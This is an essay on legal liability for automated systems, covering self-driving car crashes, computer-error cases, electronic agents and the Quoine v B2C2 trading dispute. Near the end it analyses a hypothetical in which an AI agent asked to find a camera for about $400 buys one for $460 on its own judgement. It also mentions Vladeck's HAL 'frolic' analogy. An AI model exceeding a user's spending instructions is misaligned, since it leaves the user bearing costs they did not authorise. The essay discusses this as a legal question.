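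This is close to the American rule on telegrams, which held a sender to a garbled price because he had chosen the telegraph. It is also reasonable for cruise control, because the driver still has to steer and watch the road and will normally notice if the car speeds up. It becomes less reasonable as the machine does more, because a person with less to do is more likely to stop paying attention.

Engineers rate driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, drawn up by SAE, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed, but the person must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a particular city, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

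### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. Vasquez spent much of the journey looking down towards her phone.

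The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020.

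Elish's term for someone in Vasquez's position is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a complex system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they misunderstood.

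Vasquez fits the description only partly. She had a brake pedal and one important task, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so it was not unfair to blame her. But people are bad at the job Uber gave her, which was to watch a machine work correctly for hours and react within seconds when it didn't. Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. A company whose last safeguard is a person's attention should expect it to lapse sometimes. Elish's term is useful because it draws attention to whoever designed the job.

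### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury considered a similar question about a customer's car. George McGee owned a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. He wanted it to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash of 25 April 2019. McGee was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road, where Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. He pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction, with a Chevrolet Tahoe parked beyond it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people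 standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The same order contains good evidence for both sides. In Tesla's favour, McGee agreed that it was his job to notice stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had been watching. The dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that he might have crashed even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

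On the other side, the owner's manual said Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", the system's penalty for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, put the car in park, shifted back into drive and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

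Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether the design was defective and the warnings inadequate. According to Reuters (Stempel 2025), she held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs proposed three changes:

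- software that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- cameras that checked whether the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car on sale in 2019 had all three, and that none could have prevented this crash. It also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so makers will stop adding such features if they have to pay for the crashes reckless drivers cause. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane might also brake for nothing and be hit from behind.

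The argument about deterring innovation is weakest against the first change, because Tesla had written that drivers should not use Autosteer on such roads, and a restriction would only have enforced that advice. Tesla has a better argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. The plaintiffs therefore had to persuade the jury that he took his eyes off the road because Autopilot had made him complacent. Nobody can be sure of that, because he had dropped his phone and might have looked away for it even without Autopilot.

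In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025) reported total compensatory damages of $129 million. Tesla's payment was therefore

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million in punitive damages ≈ $243 million

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant, so the judgment did not require him to pay his 67%. The jury found him twice as responsible as Tesla, but most of what Tesla owed was punitive damages for its own conduct rather than its share of the loss.

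The victims were bystanders, and this mattered because in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, however defective the car. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. An earlier post from the same school, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, describes a previous trial over a fatal crash. The driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla completely.

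Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the attorneys general of all three states sided with Tesla in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The plaintiffs filed their answer in September. The appeal was still undecided on 9 November, when Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported that Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside.

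Elish's account predicts the 67% of the blame assigned to McGee, but not the share assigned to Tesla. McGee is not a very good example of a moral crumple zone anyway, because he had his foot on the accelerator and so had more control than Vasquez did. But the jury could find both him and Tesla at fault for the same few seconds without deciding which of them had really been driving. The tool classification can easily accommodate this shared blame, because both parties were legal persons.

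### Replacing the driver

McGee and Vasquez were sitting behind a steering wheel. Google wanted to build a car without one, which was a problem because American safety standards for new vehicles often refer to the driver. A rule might, for example, require mirrors that give the driver a certain view. In February 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, told Google in a letter that it would interpret "driver" in Google's proposed design as the self-driving system, not any of the occupants.

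The regulator's letter to Google, which newspapers treated as important, only interpreted rules about how to build cars. It did not make the software a legal person or specify who would pay for an accident. A machine can count as the "driver" under a rule about mirrors without having legal duties to anyone. The letter also solved only part of Google's problem, because some standards required equipment such as a brake pedal worked by the driver's foot, and the regulator said that reinterpreting the word "driver" could not remove those requirements.

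Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by dividing the driver's legal responsibilities among different parties. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it under safety principles meant to ensure that it drives at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation. The entity commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it should disclose.

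A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". This person is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but remains responsible for matters like insurance. The immunity can end if the car issues a "transition demand", a warning that the person must take over. It lasts for a set period after the warning, and then the person is legally the driver again, whether or not they have touched the wheel. Cars that carry only passengers have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must oversee them.

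An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly and may then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The government has said it aims to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so its main provisions have not yet been applied to a serious accident.

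California began with traffic violations and did not change its rules on compensation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. The state had already passed a law that, from July 2026, allows an officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine. It is useful mainly because the department also issues the permits and can restrict a company whose cars keep breaking the rules.

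None of these three schemes treats the car as a wrongdoer. The law professor David Vladeck, however, argues in *Machines Without Principals* that fully autonomous machines, perhaps beginning with driverless cars, will no longer be tools. His example is HAL, the computer that kills members of its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He compares HAL to an agent who goes off on a "frolic" of his own and so stops acting for his principal, like the chauffeur who took his employer's car out for pleasure.

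The comparison might fit a car that drove to the beach instead of its passenger's destination. In most accidents, though, the car would be doing its assigned job badly, for example by turning illegally on the way to the address its passenger entered. An employer has to pay when a delivery driver causes an accident that way, so even on Vladeck's analogy the company would normally remain responsible.

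### A driverless car hits a cyclist

Suppose a car makes an illegal turn and breaks a cyclist's leg. The injury costs her £40,000, but a court finds her one-quarter to blame because she was riding without lights, so she is entitled to £30,000.

If a human was driving, the case is routine. The driver may face prosecution for careless driving. The cyclist shows that the driver was negligent, and his insurer pays her £30,000. Under Florida's rule, she could also sue the owner who had lent him the car.

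Suppose the car was driving itself and its only occupant was asleep in the back. The occupant was not careless. The Florida rule does not obviously help either, because it makes an owner pay for a driver's negligence, and this car had no driver. The cyclist could try to show that the company running the car had tested or maintained it carelessly, or that its design was defective. Hiring experts to argue about software for several years, as the plaintiffs did against Tesla, may be worth it after a fatal crash but probably isn't for £30,000. This is one reason the European Union has revised its product liability law to make defects in complex products easier to prove.

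A judge determined to help her could return to the argument Powell rejected, that cars belong in the same class as vicious bulls. Powell rejected it because a car was usually harmless until a person intervened, and the Florida judges agreed that this distinguished a car from a wild animal. A driverless car can leave the garage and hit someone with nobody at the controls. Under the Florida court's definition, it therefore belongs with wild animals and explosives, which can injure people without immediate human help, and its owner might be strictly liable for the harm it causes.

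This would get the cyclist her money, but the law holds tiger owners strictly liable because tigers are unusually dangerous even when their owners are careful. If driverless cars turn out to have fewer accidents than human drivers, it would be odd to apply the same rule to them but not to the more dangerous cars that people drive.

If a self-driving car makes an illegal turn and causes an accident that leaves a cyclist with £30,000 in losses, the British scheme requires the insurer to pay her once she shows that the car caused the accident while driving itself. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If the insurer thinks the software was defective, it can bring a claim against the maker, and it has the money and probably the records of similar accidents to support one. The regulator separately decides what to do about the illegal turn. It might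 find that the car misread a temporary road sign and order a correction to every car with the same software, which no court could achieve by fining one driver.

However, nobody is prosecuted for the turn itself. If a human driver had made it and the cyclist had died, the driver might have been convicted of causing death by careless driving. The self-driving entity can be penalised for allowing its cars to break the rules, and its managers can be prosecuted if they hid safety problems. But if they were honest and the software was wrong on one occasion, there may be no individual to blame. This is not clearly a defect in the scheme. The cyclist has been compensated, the fault may have been corrected, and punishing a person picked to take the blame would only bring back the moral crumple zone.

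The scheme is most likely to produce one during the handover between car and human. Suppose the occupant is reading a book in the driving seat, and the car issues a transition demand shortly before the junction. If the car makes the illegal turn during the transition period, she is immune. If she doesn't react and the car makes the same turn just after the period ends, she can be prosecuted. This is fair if the warning was loud and she had time to look up, understand the junction and take the wheel. If the warning was faint or the period too short, she is in much the same position as Vasquez, legally responsible for a car she had little chance of controlling. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring a noticeable warning and enough time to respond. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* proposes using the Act as a model for deciding liability when AI agents cause harm. Any such scheme would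 also have to set a transition period, and an agent that sends a thousand emails a minute may not leave its user much time to respond.

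## How courts and drafters made the computer a tool in law

Companies were blaming their computers in court more than fifty years before Air Canada blamed its chatbot. American judges rejected the excuse case by case, and statutes and legal reference works later stated much the same answer as a general rule.

### Trusting the printout

Ford Motor Credit lent people money to buy cars. In the 1960s its computer listed Hitchcock, a customer in Georgia, as behind on her instalments because the accounting department had failed to enter some of her payments. When the company sent a man to repossess her car, she showed him two money order receipts and a copy of a cashier's cheque. He told his superiors, who ordered him to take the car anyway. Chandler (1977), in *Computer Transactions*, reports that the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld an award of exemplary damages, an extra sum meant to punish the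 defendant. The jury could find that the company knew it had no good reason to take the car.

The same lender lost a similar case in Kentucky, *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens*. The court upheld punitive damages and said that trust in a computer's infallibility "is hardly a defense" when the company had repeated, obvious chances to avoid the error.

Neither result required a theory of computers. In Hitchcock's case, a missing entry produced a wrong printout, but people then heard about the receipts and chose to believe the printout. They would have been just as much at fault if a clerk had kept the ledger by hand. The case would be harder if a lender's system switched off a borrower's engine as soon as it wrongly recorded a missed payment, because nobody would have had the chance to see her receipts and ignore them. She would be just as stranded and might recover her ordinary losses, but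 she would struggle to show that anyone had acted wilfully.

A victim also has to find out about the error. Chandler describes Paul Cowan, whom Brooklyn police arrested for possessing marijuana in 1970. The authorities dropped the charge two months later, but the FBI's records still showed it as open when he applied to drive a cab in Boston, and he lost his licence. Chandler thought the case unusual only because Cowan discovered the mistake.

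Lawyers of the period also saw risks in avoiding computers. Bigelow (1977), in *Introduction*, warned that directors could be liable for failing to use this modern tool if all their competitors had up-to-date accounts and their own books were years behind. He also warned against "blind reliance", citing a case against Columbia Gas of Ohio. According to Chandler, the company let its computer estimate customers' gas bills. One customer received several bills of $10 to $15 and then, after someone finally read her meter, a bill for almost $200.

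### *State Farm v. Bockhorst*

A fuller discussion of a company's responsibility for its computer came in the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst, who lived in Kansas, let his car insurance lapse on 24 August 1969 by not paying the premium. The events that led to the lawsuit began on Saturday 4 October:

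- At about 12:45 a.m., he had an accident that killed a pedestrian.
- Later that morning, he posted a cheque for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent. He then went to see Dame and told him about the accident.
- At about 1 p.m., Dame collected the cheque from the post office and forwarded it to State Farm's regional office in Missouri. He did not mention the accident or the time at which he had received the cheque.

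On Monday, Dame told the area's claims adjuster, who investigated and telephoned the claims superintendent at the regional office. Both men doubted that Bockhorst was covered, and the superintendent warned the head of the division that processed policies. Meanwhile, that division processed the cheque as usual. Its computer had no information about the accident or the time of payment and automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October. It waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that his cover had started only at 1 p.m.

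State Farm argued on appeal that the policy had been void from the start, because Bockhorst knew about the accident when he paid. Judge Murrah replied that, unlike Bockhorst, the customers in the cases the company cited had hidden their losses. No rule stopped an insurer from choosing to cover a loss it knew about.

The company also argued that it had never made that choice. Under Kansas law, a company waives a right only if it knows all the facts and gives up the right intentionally. According to trial testimony, the policy division learned of the accident only after the payment was in the computer and nobody could take it out. State Farm therefore described the reinstatement as the unavoidable result of a mechanical process.

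Murrah disagreed. He held "one hand of the company" responsible for knowing what the other hand knew. He also noted the company's concession that nobody would have entered the payment into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident. If Dame had given the time of receipt, the policy would have started at 1 p.m. The mistakes were therefore human. Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and explained that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply.

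Murrah's finding of intention is strange, because no one at State Farm had decided to insure Bockhorst for the night of the accident. The staff who knew about the accident doubted that he was covered, and the computer that renewed his policy had no record of the accident. Murrah combined the staff's knowledge with the computer's act and attributed an intentional waiver to the company. But if a clerk in the policy division had reinstated the policy by hand without talking to the claims department, State Farm would still have had to answer for what the claims department knew, so using a computer left it no worse off.

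The decision is more generous to Bockhorst than the Air Canada decision was to Moffatt, who bought a ticket because of what the chatbot had said. Bockhorst had his accident before the notice arrived, so he cannot have relied on it when he drove. Dame left out a time, so the computer started the policy just after midnight, and Bockhorst gained cover for a night on which he had been uninsured. Someone who finds this unfair can object to the rule on waiver and still accept the tool classification.

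The following year, in *Port City State Bank v. American National Bank*, the same court excused a bank that missed the deadline for returning two cheques because its newly installed computer had broken down. Chandler explains that a statute allowed late returns in an emergency, and that the bank had processed the cheques by other means and worked diligently to repair the machine. State Farm had tried to disown a notice that its computer issued in its name, whereas the bank only had to show that it had taken proper care to meet a deadline. Classifying both computers as tools did not decide which rule applied.

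A firm that ran a computer for somebody else could also face claims. One data-processing firm made errors in the figures used to appraise a school building, so the building was underinsured when it burned down. The school had no contract with the firm, but in 1973 a federal court in Illinois let the school's negligence claim proceed because the firm had known that the school would rely on the figures.

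### Can a machine agree to anything?

A contract requires two parties to agree, and a machine does not agree in the ordinary sense. Judges faced this problem well before computers, because companies sold things through coin-operated machines. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, cite a 1933 American decision that a coin-operated gas meter could sell gas "without any working human agency", and an English case in which a garage made a contract with a driver when its machine issued a parking ticket. In a later case from Singapore, a website confirmed orders within minutes for laser printers mistakenly priced far too low. The court held that these automatic replies had made contracts, but set the contracts aside because of the mistake.

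Wein, the law professor who wanted victims to be able to sue machines, had found cases that seemed to support the opposite view. In *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank* (1945), a customer put a bag in a bank's night depository, and a Pennsylvania court said that an inanimate depository could not consciously receive it for the bank. On this view, a company that replaced its cashier with a machine might no longer be able to make agreements.

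Seng and Tan reply that the court did hold the bank responsible for looking after the bag, and denied only that the bank already owed the customer the money, because a debt required some further act by the bank. If a thief empties the depository overnight, a bank that is only looking after the bag is liable if it was careless, whereas a bank that owes the money must pay even if nobody was. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later accepted that a night deposit could create a debt.

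This reading is convincing, because the bank could have promised in advance to owe the money from the moment the bag dropped. A machine can carry out a decision its owner has already made, as a gas meter does when its owner has settled every term of the sale before anyone inserts a coin. The owner of a program that chooses the terms has not settled them all in advance.

### The "electronic agent"

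The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a text written for American states to adopt, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that a person uses to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, it is not a legal agent. The drafters' official comments, which Seng and Tan quote, describe it as a machine with a "tool function".

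Suppose a wholesaler's program orders paper whenever the stock falls below 20 boxes. One night it orders 100 boxes from a supplier, whose own program accepts the order. Both programs are electronic agents, and the two companies have a contract even though everyone at both was asleep. The drafters explained that the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine, so it is enough that somebody at the wholesaler chose the figure of 20 and left the program running.

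The comments also give a reason for holding the wholesaler to the order. Whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, since the tool "has no independent volition of its own". The drafters add that an electronic agent, once someone activates it, can start transactions and respond to others without further attention. Both points hold for the paper program, which, like a thermostat, works without supervision but has no will.

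The drafters also thought it conceivable that, within the Act's useful life, programs would be able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Such programs might learn from experience, modify their own instructions and even devise new ones. If that happened, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to recognise the new capabilities.

Now suppose that the wholesaler's program detects that paper becomes more expensive every August, drops the rule about 20 boxes, and orders 4,000 boxes in July. The definition still fits, because the wholesaler is using a program that initiates an action without review. The reason given in the comments fits less well, because nobody chose to buy 4,000 boxes and a program that rewrites its own rule looks at least slightly more like something with a will of its own.

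The drafters did not explain what a court should conclude. They may have meant that a learning program is still an electronic agent, so its orders are valid and its user must pay for them. They may instead have meant that such a program could stop being a mere tool, which would remove their stated reason for holding the user responsible.

It is more plausible that the drafters meant the program to remain an electronic agent. A supplier that has shipped 4,000 boxes of paper cannot tell whether a fixed rule or a learned one produced the order, and it would be odd if the wholesaler could return the paper by proving that its software was unusually capable. But a court that reasoned this way would need a better ground than the program's lack of volition. It could say that the wholesaler put the program in a position to place orders in its name and stood to gain from them, which would be true however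 the program worked.

International drafters avoided this difficulty. The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts also accepts contracts made by automated systems, but in 2007 the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, explained that this did not give a computer rights or obligations. A message that a computer generates by itself counts as "originating" from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates. This explanation does not depend on volition, so it covers both the order for 100 boxes and the order for 4,000.

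### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, only a legal person can be a principal or an agent. A program is not a legal person, so the *Restatement* classes it as an instrumentality of whoever uses it.

In one of its examples, a parent who gives a child internet access may have to pay for what the child orders, because a child can be a parent's agent. The computer cannot be the parent's agent, since it is not a person. Seng and Tan point out that the child needs enough understanding to do the job. Understanding is not sufficient, though, because a program that understood online shopping better than the child would still lack the child's legal status.

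In another example, a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a neighbourhood store, and he pays the store later. He owes the store for any beer the dog collects, even if he did not send the dog that day. The dog is not his agent, so he has bought the beer himself *through* the dog. The example draws on a Massachusetts robbery case in which the court treated the robber's German shepherd as a dangerous weapon.

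Dogs have purposes, and this one may have set off on its own initiative. The *Restatement* can therefore class things as instruments without assuming that instruments have no purposes, the most doubtful premise in the philosophical argument for the tool view. The example is an easy case, however, because the dog did what its owner had trained it to do. If it brought home something it had not been trained to fetch, such as champagne, the store would have a harder time claiming that the owner had ordered it.

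Dalton Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the *Restatement* classes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". He thinks its drafters had in mind automated systems, which mostly work in structured surroundings, and he argues that the law should recognise a system as a person if it can handle unexpected events. The wording leaves room for change, but a program cannot pass the test merely by becoming more capable, because the test is whether the law allows a thing to hold rights and duties. Dalton Powell's fallback is to put a program in control of a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would already be a legal person and could act as an agent without any improvement in the software.

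### Blame and credit

If a computer's mistakes count as its user's mistakes, it seems fair that its inventions and pictures should count as the user's work. Stephen Thaler instead applied for patents that named his neural network, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia accepted that the machine could be an inventor, but the English Court of Appeal held that year that it could not. An Australian appeal court overturned Beach's decision in 2022.

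Seng and Tan are sceptical about what DABUS did. Thaler claimed that it "perceives and thinks like a person" but gave few details, and his published research described it more modestly, as a new arrangement of neural networks. Seng and Tan regard it as one more tool that reflects what people decided to achieve.

Someone who agrees with them might expect Thaler to be the inventor, just as the biologist, not the microscope, is the discoverer of a bacterium. If DABUS produced the invention in the way Thaler described, his claim is weaker than the biologist's, because the biologist works out what is under the microscope, whereas Thaler built the system and the idea came from it. If he exaggerated and did the important thinking himself, he could have put his own name on the application.

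Copyright raises the question more often, because anyone can ask a program for a picture. It normally requires an author whose own choices give the work its form. A photographer taking a picture of a heron makes many such choices, including the lens, the light and the moment. Someone who types "a heron at dawn" into an image generator and uses the first result has chosen very little besides the subject.

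Suppose the café owner's heron turns out to be a close copy of a living artist's painting. The tool classification suggests that the artist should complain to the owner, who used the program and printed the result. The owner could be liable even if she had never seen the painting. Now suppose the heron is original and a rival café copies it. The owner may have no copyright to enforce, because it is hard to call the feathers and the reeds her expression.

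The rules have different purposes, which explains the apparent unfairness. State Farm had to honour a policy that nobody there had decided to issue, partly because customers need to know who is responsible for a company's notices. Nobody needs similar protection when the café owner claims to have created the picture of a heron. Authorship is partly a claim about what a person did, and attributing all of the program's choices to her would make that claim false. Authorship also comes in degrees. She would have a much better claim to the picture if she had rejected 300 versions, moved the sun and repainted the wing, but her liability to the artist need not depend on how hard she worked.

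She does keep other benefits. If her ordering software negotiates 10% off the price of eggs, she gets the discount, because treating the software as her tool in contract law both binds her to its bad bargains and lets her enforce its good ones. In copyright, the tool classification does not settle who deserves the credit. A legislature could still give the rights in machine-made pictures to whoever started the program, perhaps to encourage investment, but it would need to defend that choice on its own merits.

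### Seng and Tan's defence

Seng and Tan think the law needs only what they call the instrumentality principle, which treats what a person does through an instrument as that person's own act. Other scholars have proposed treating programs as legal agents, so that users have to honour the contracts the programs make and victims have someone to sue. Seng and Tan answer that the instrumentality principle already achieves both.

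Seng and Tan argue that even a program's surprising behavior comes from people, because people decide what counts as success for it. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket turned the wrong way 37 seconds after launch, at a cost of about $370 million. An inquiry traced the seemingly mysterious failure to a simple software bug. Twenty years later AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. Seng and Tan say that both programs stayed within the limits people had set for them.

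That may be true, but the rocket and AlphaGo examples are different. An engineer could point to the mistake in the rocket's software. AlphaGo's developers gave it the aim of winning but did not choose the move, which shows that a person can set a program's aim without foreseeing what it will do. Setting the aim is a good reason to attribute the program's acts to that person, but a weak reason to find them careless.

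Seng and Tan also relied on the claim, made in 2021, that existing programs could not solve a wide variety of tasks, including new ones. That description no longer fits general-purpose AI agents well. But their conclusion about legal status does not depend on it, because they hold that even a conscious program could not be a legal agent until the law made it a person.

Their most practical argument concerns online auctions. They assume that the buyer, the seller and the auction site each have software acting for them, and they assign each loss to whoever was responsible for the error. For example, a buyer wants a camera and will pay up to $400. If he types $4,000 by mistake and wins at $900, he has to pay. If he sends his software to the wrong auctioneer, he bears that loss too. But if he types $400 correctly and a fault in the software makes it bid $900, the site that developed and runs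 the software should bear the loss.

### Dahiyat's objection

Dahiyat (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, accepts that the user should answer for simple machines, such as cash machines and the ticket machine in the English parking case, which does not respond when a driver swears at it. The owner of such a machine knows, or ought to know, what it will do. By contrast, even the programmers of an advanced software agent cannot foresee everything it will do. It may alter the terms of a deal or invent new ones, and Dahiyat imagines one agent that sells shares it should have bought and another that crashes somebody's server.

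If the law treats everything a program issues as coming from its user, the user is fully responsible for these surprises. Dahiyat finds this unconvincing when the user played no conscious part in the decision, and he doubts that an ordinary consumer could find out where the fault lay. He proposes one standard of responsibility for software that acts autonomously and unattended, and another for software that acts automatically under a person's supervision.

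To test the objection, suppose the camera buyer now asks an AI agent to find him a good camera for about $400. It buys a used one for $460 from a seller who refuses returns, because it rated the lens as worth the extra money. He typed what he meant, and the software did not malfunction. Seng and Tan divide losses according to who made the error, but it is not clear that anyone made one here.

The buyer should have to pay the seller, who could not see the buyer's instructions and had no reason to think that $460 was too much. Dahiyat's objection is stronger in the dispute between the buyer and the company that supplied the agent. The buyer can be held to the bargain without bearing the loss in the end, as the lumber dealer in Maine was.

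The dealer had better evidence than the camera buyer would have, because his telegram had arrived with a word missing. The camera buyer would have to persuade a court that the agent's judgement was defective, even though another customer might have been happy with the lens. The supplier's terms might also limit his compensation to the price of a month's subscription, much as Western Union's printed form limited what its customers could recover.

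The instrumentality principle is harder to apply to accidents than to contracts. Vicarious liability requires an employee, so Seng and Tan would ask whether the user was careless in selecting, testing, operating or monitoring the program. Carelessness may be difficult to prove, but they argue that a victim would have to prove fault on either theory, and that computer logs and court-ordered disclosure would help.

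Courts may also infer carelessness from the accident itself, if such accidents do not usually happen without carelessness and the defendant had sole control of the thing that caused the harm. Chandler expected victims of computer errors to rely on this rule, since a malfunction may last a billionth of a second and nobody can watch it happen. He thought their success would depend on how reliable judges believed computers normally were.

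But Seng and Tan's reply does not address whose fault the victim must prove. Take the patient whose obvious heart attack the hospital's neural network missed. If a court treated the network as the hospital's employee and judged it by a doctor's standard, the patient would only have to show that this diagnosis was negligent, and he would win. Under the instrumentality principle, he must show that the hospital was careless in choosing or running the network, and the hospital can answer that it chose the better diagnostician. He would probably get nothing unless a legislature made hospitals strictly liable for such errors, which it could do while still treating the network as a tool.

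## Two trading programs: Quoine v B2C2

Many legal rules depend on what people knew when they acted as well as what they did. The instrumentality principle treats a program's act as its user's, but the user may be asleep and unaware of it at the time. This happened on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore in 2017, and judges later disagreed about whether the resulting trades should stand.

### A forgotten update

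Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded one cryptocurrency for another. It also traded there, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. This program did about 98% of the market-making, the constant offering to buy and sell that keeps a market going. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The automatic warning for such failures was off. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out.

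Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy back the ether they owed, based on the available offers. With few sellers left, the estimate rose until, late on 19 April, the software calculated that neither customer could safely cover the loan. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best available price. The first purchases were at the usual price of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Once those offers were gone, the price climbed as high as 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m. the cheapest remaining seller was an English trading firm, B2C2, whose program was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin.

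B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the co-founder who wrote nearly all of the software, realised that there might one day be no offers to calculate from, so he gave the program fallback prices, including 10 bitcoins for selling one ether.

According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.52 bitcoins. At the usual price it would have received

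309.25 × 0.04 ≈ 12.37 bitcoins

so it gained about 3,080 bitcoins. B2C2's software used a value of $1,200 per bitcoin for its internal checks, which makes the gain about $3.7 million, on ether worth some $15,000. The buyers did not have most of these bitcoins. Pulsar's account held 13.5, but the exchange deducted more than 3,000 because nobody had programmed it to check the balance first.

The next day Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made a completed order "irreversible". Quoine had stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this was not part of the contract, because Quoine had never told its customers that the terms had changed.

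### Knowing about someone else's mistake

Quoine's main defence was that the trades resulted from a mistake. People who make a bad bargain by mistake normally have to keep to it, unless the other side knew about the mistake. In the Singapore case about laser printers, an employee had changed the price on a website from $3,854 to $66, and customers ordered more than 4,000 printers. The seller did not have to fill the orders of the buyers who sued, because they had realised that the price was wrong.

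Singapore law has two versions of this exception. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and also behaved improperly.

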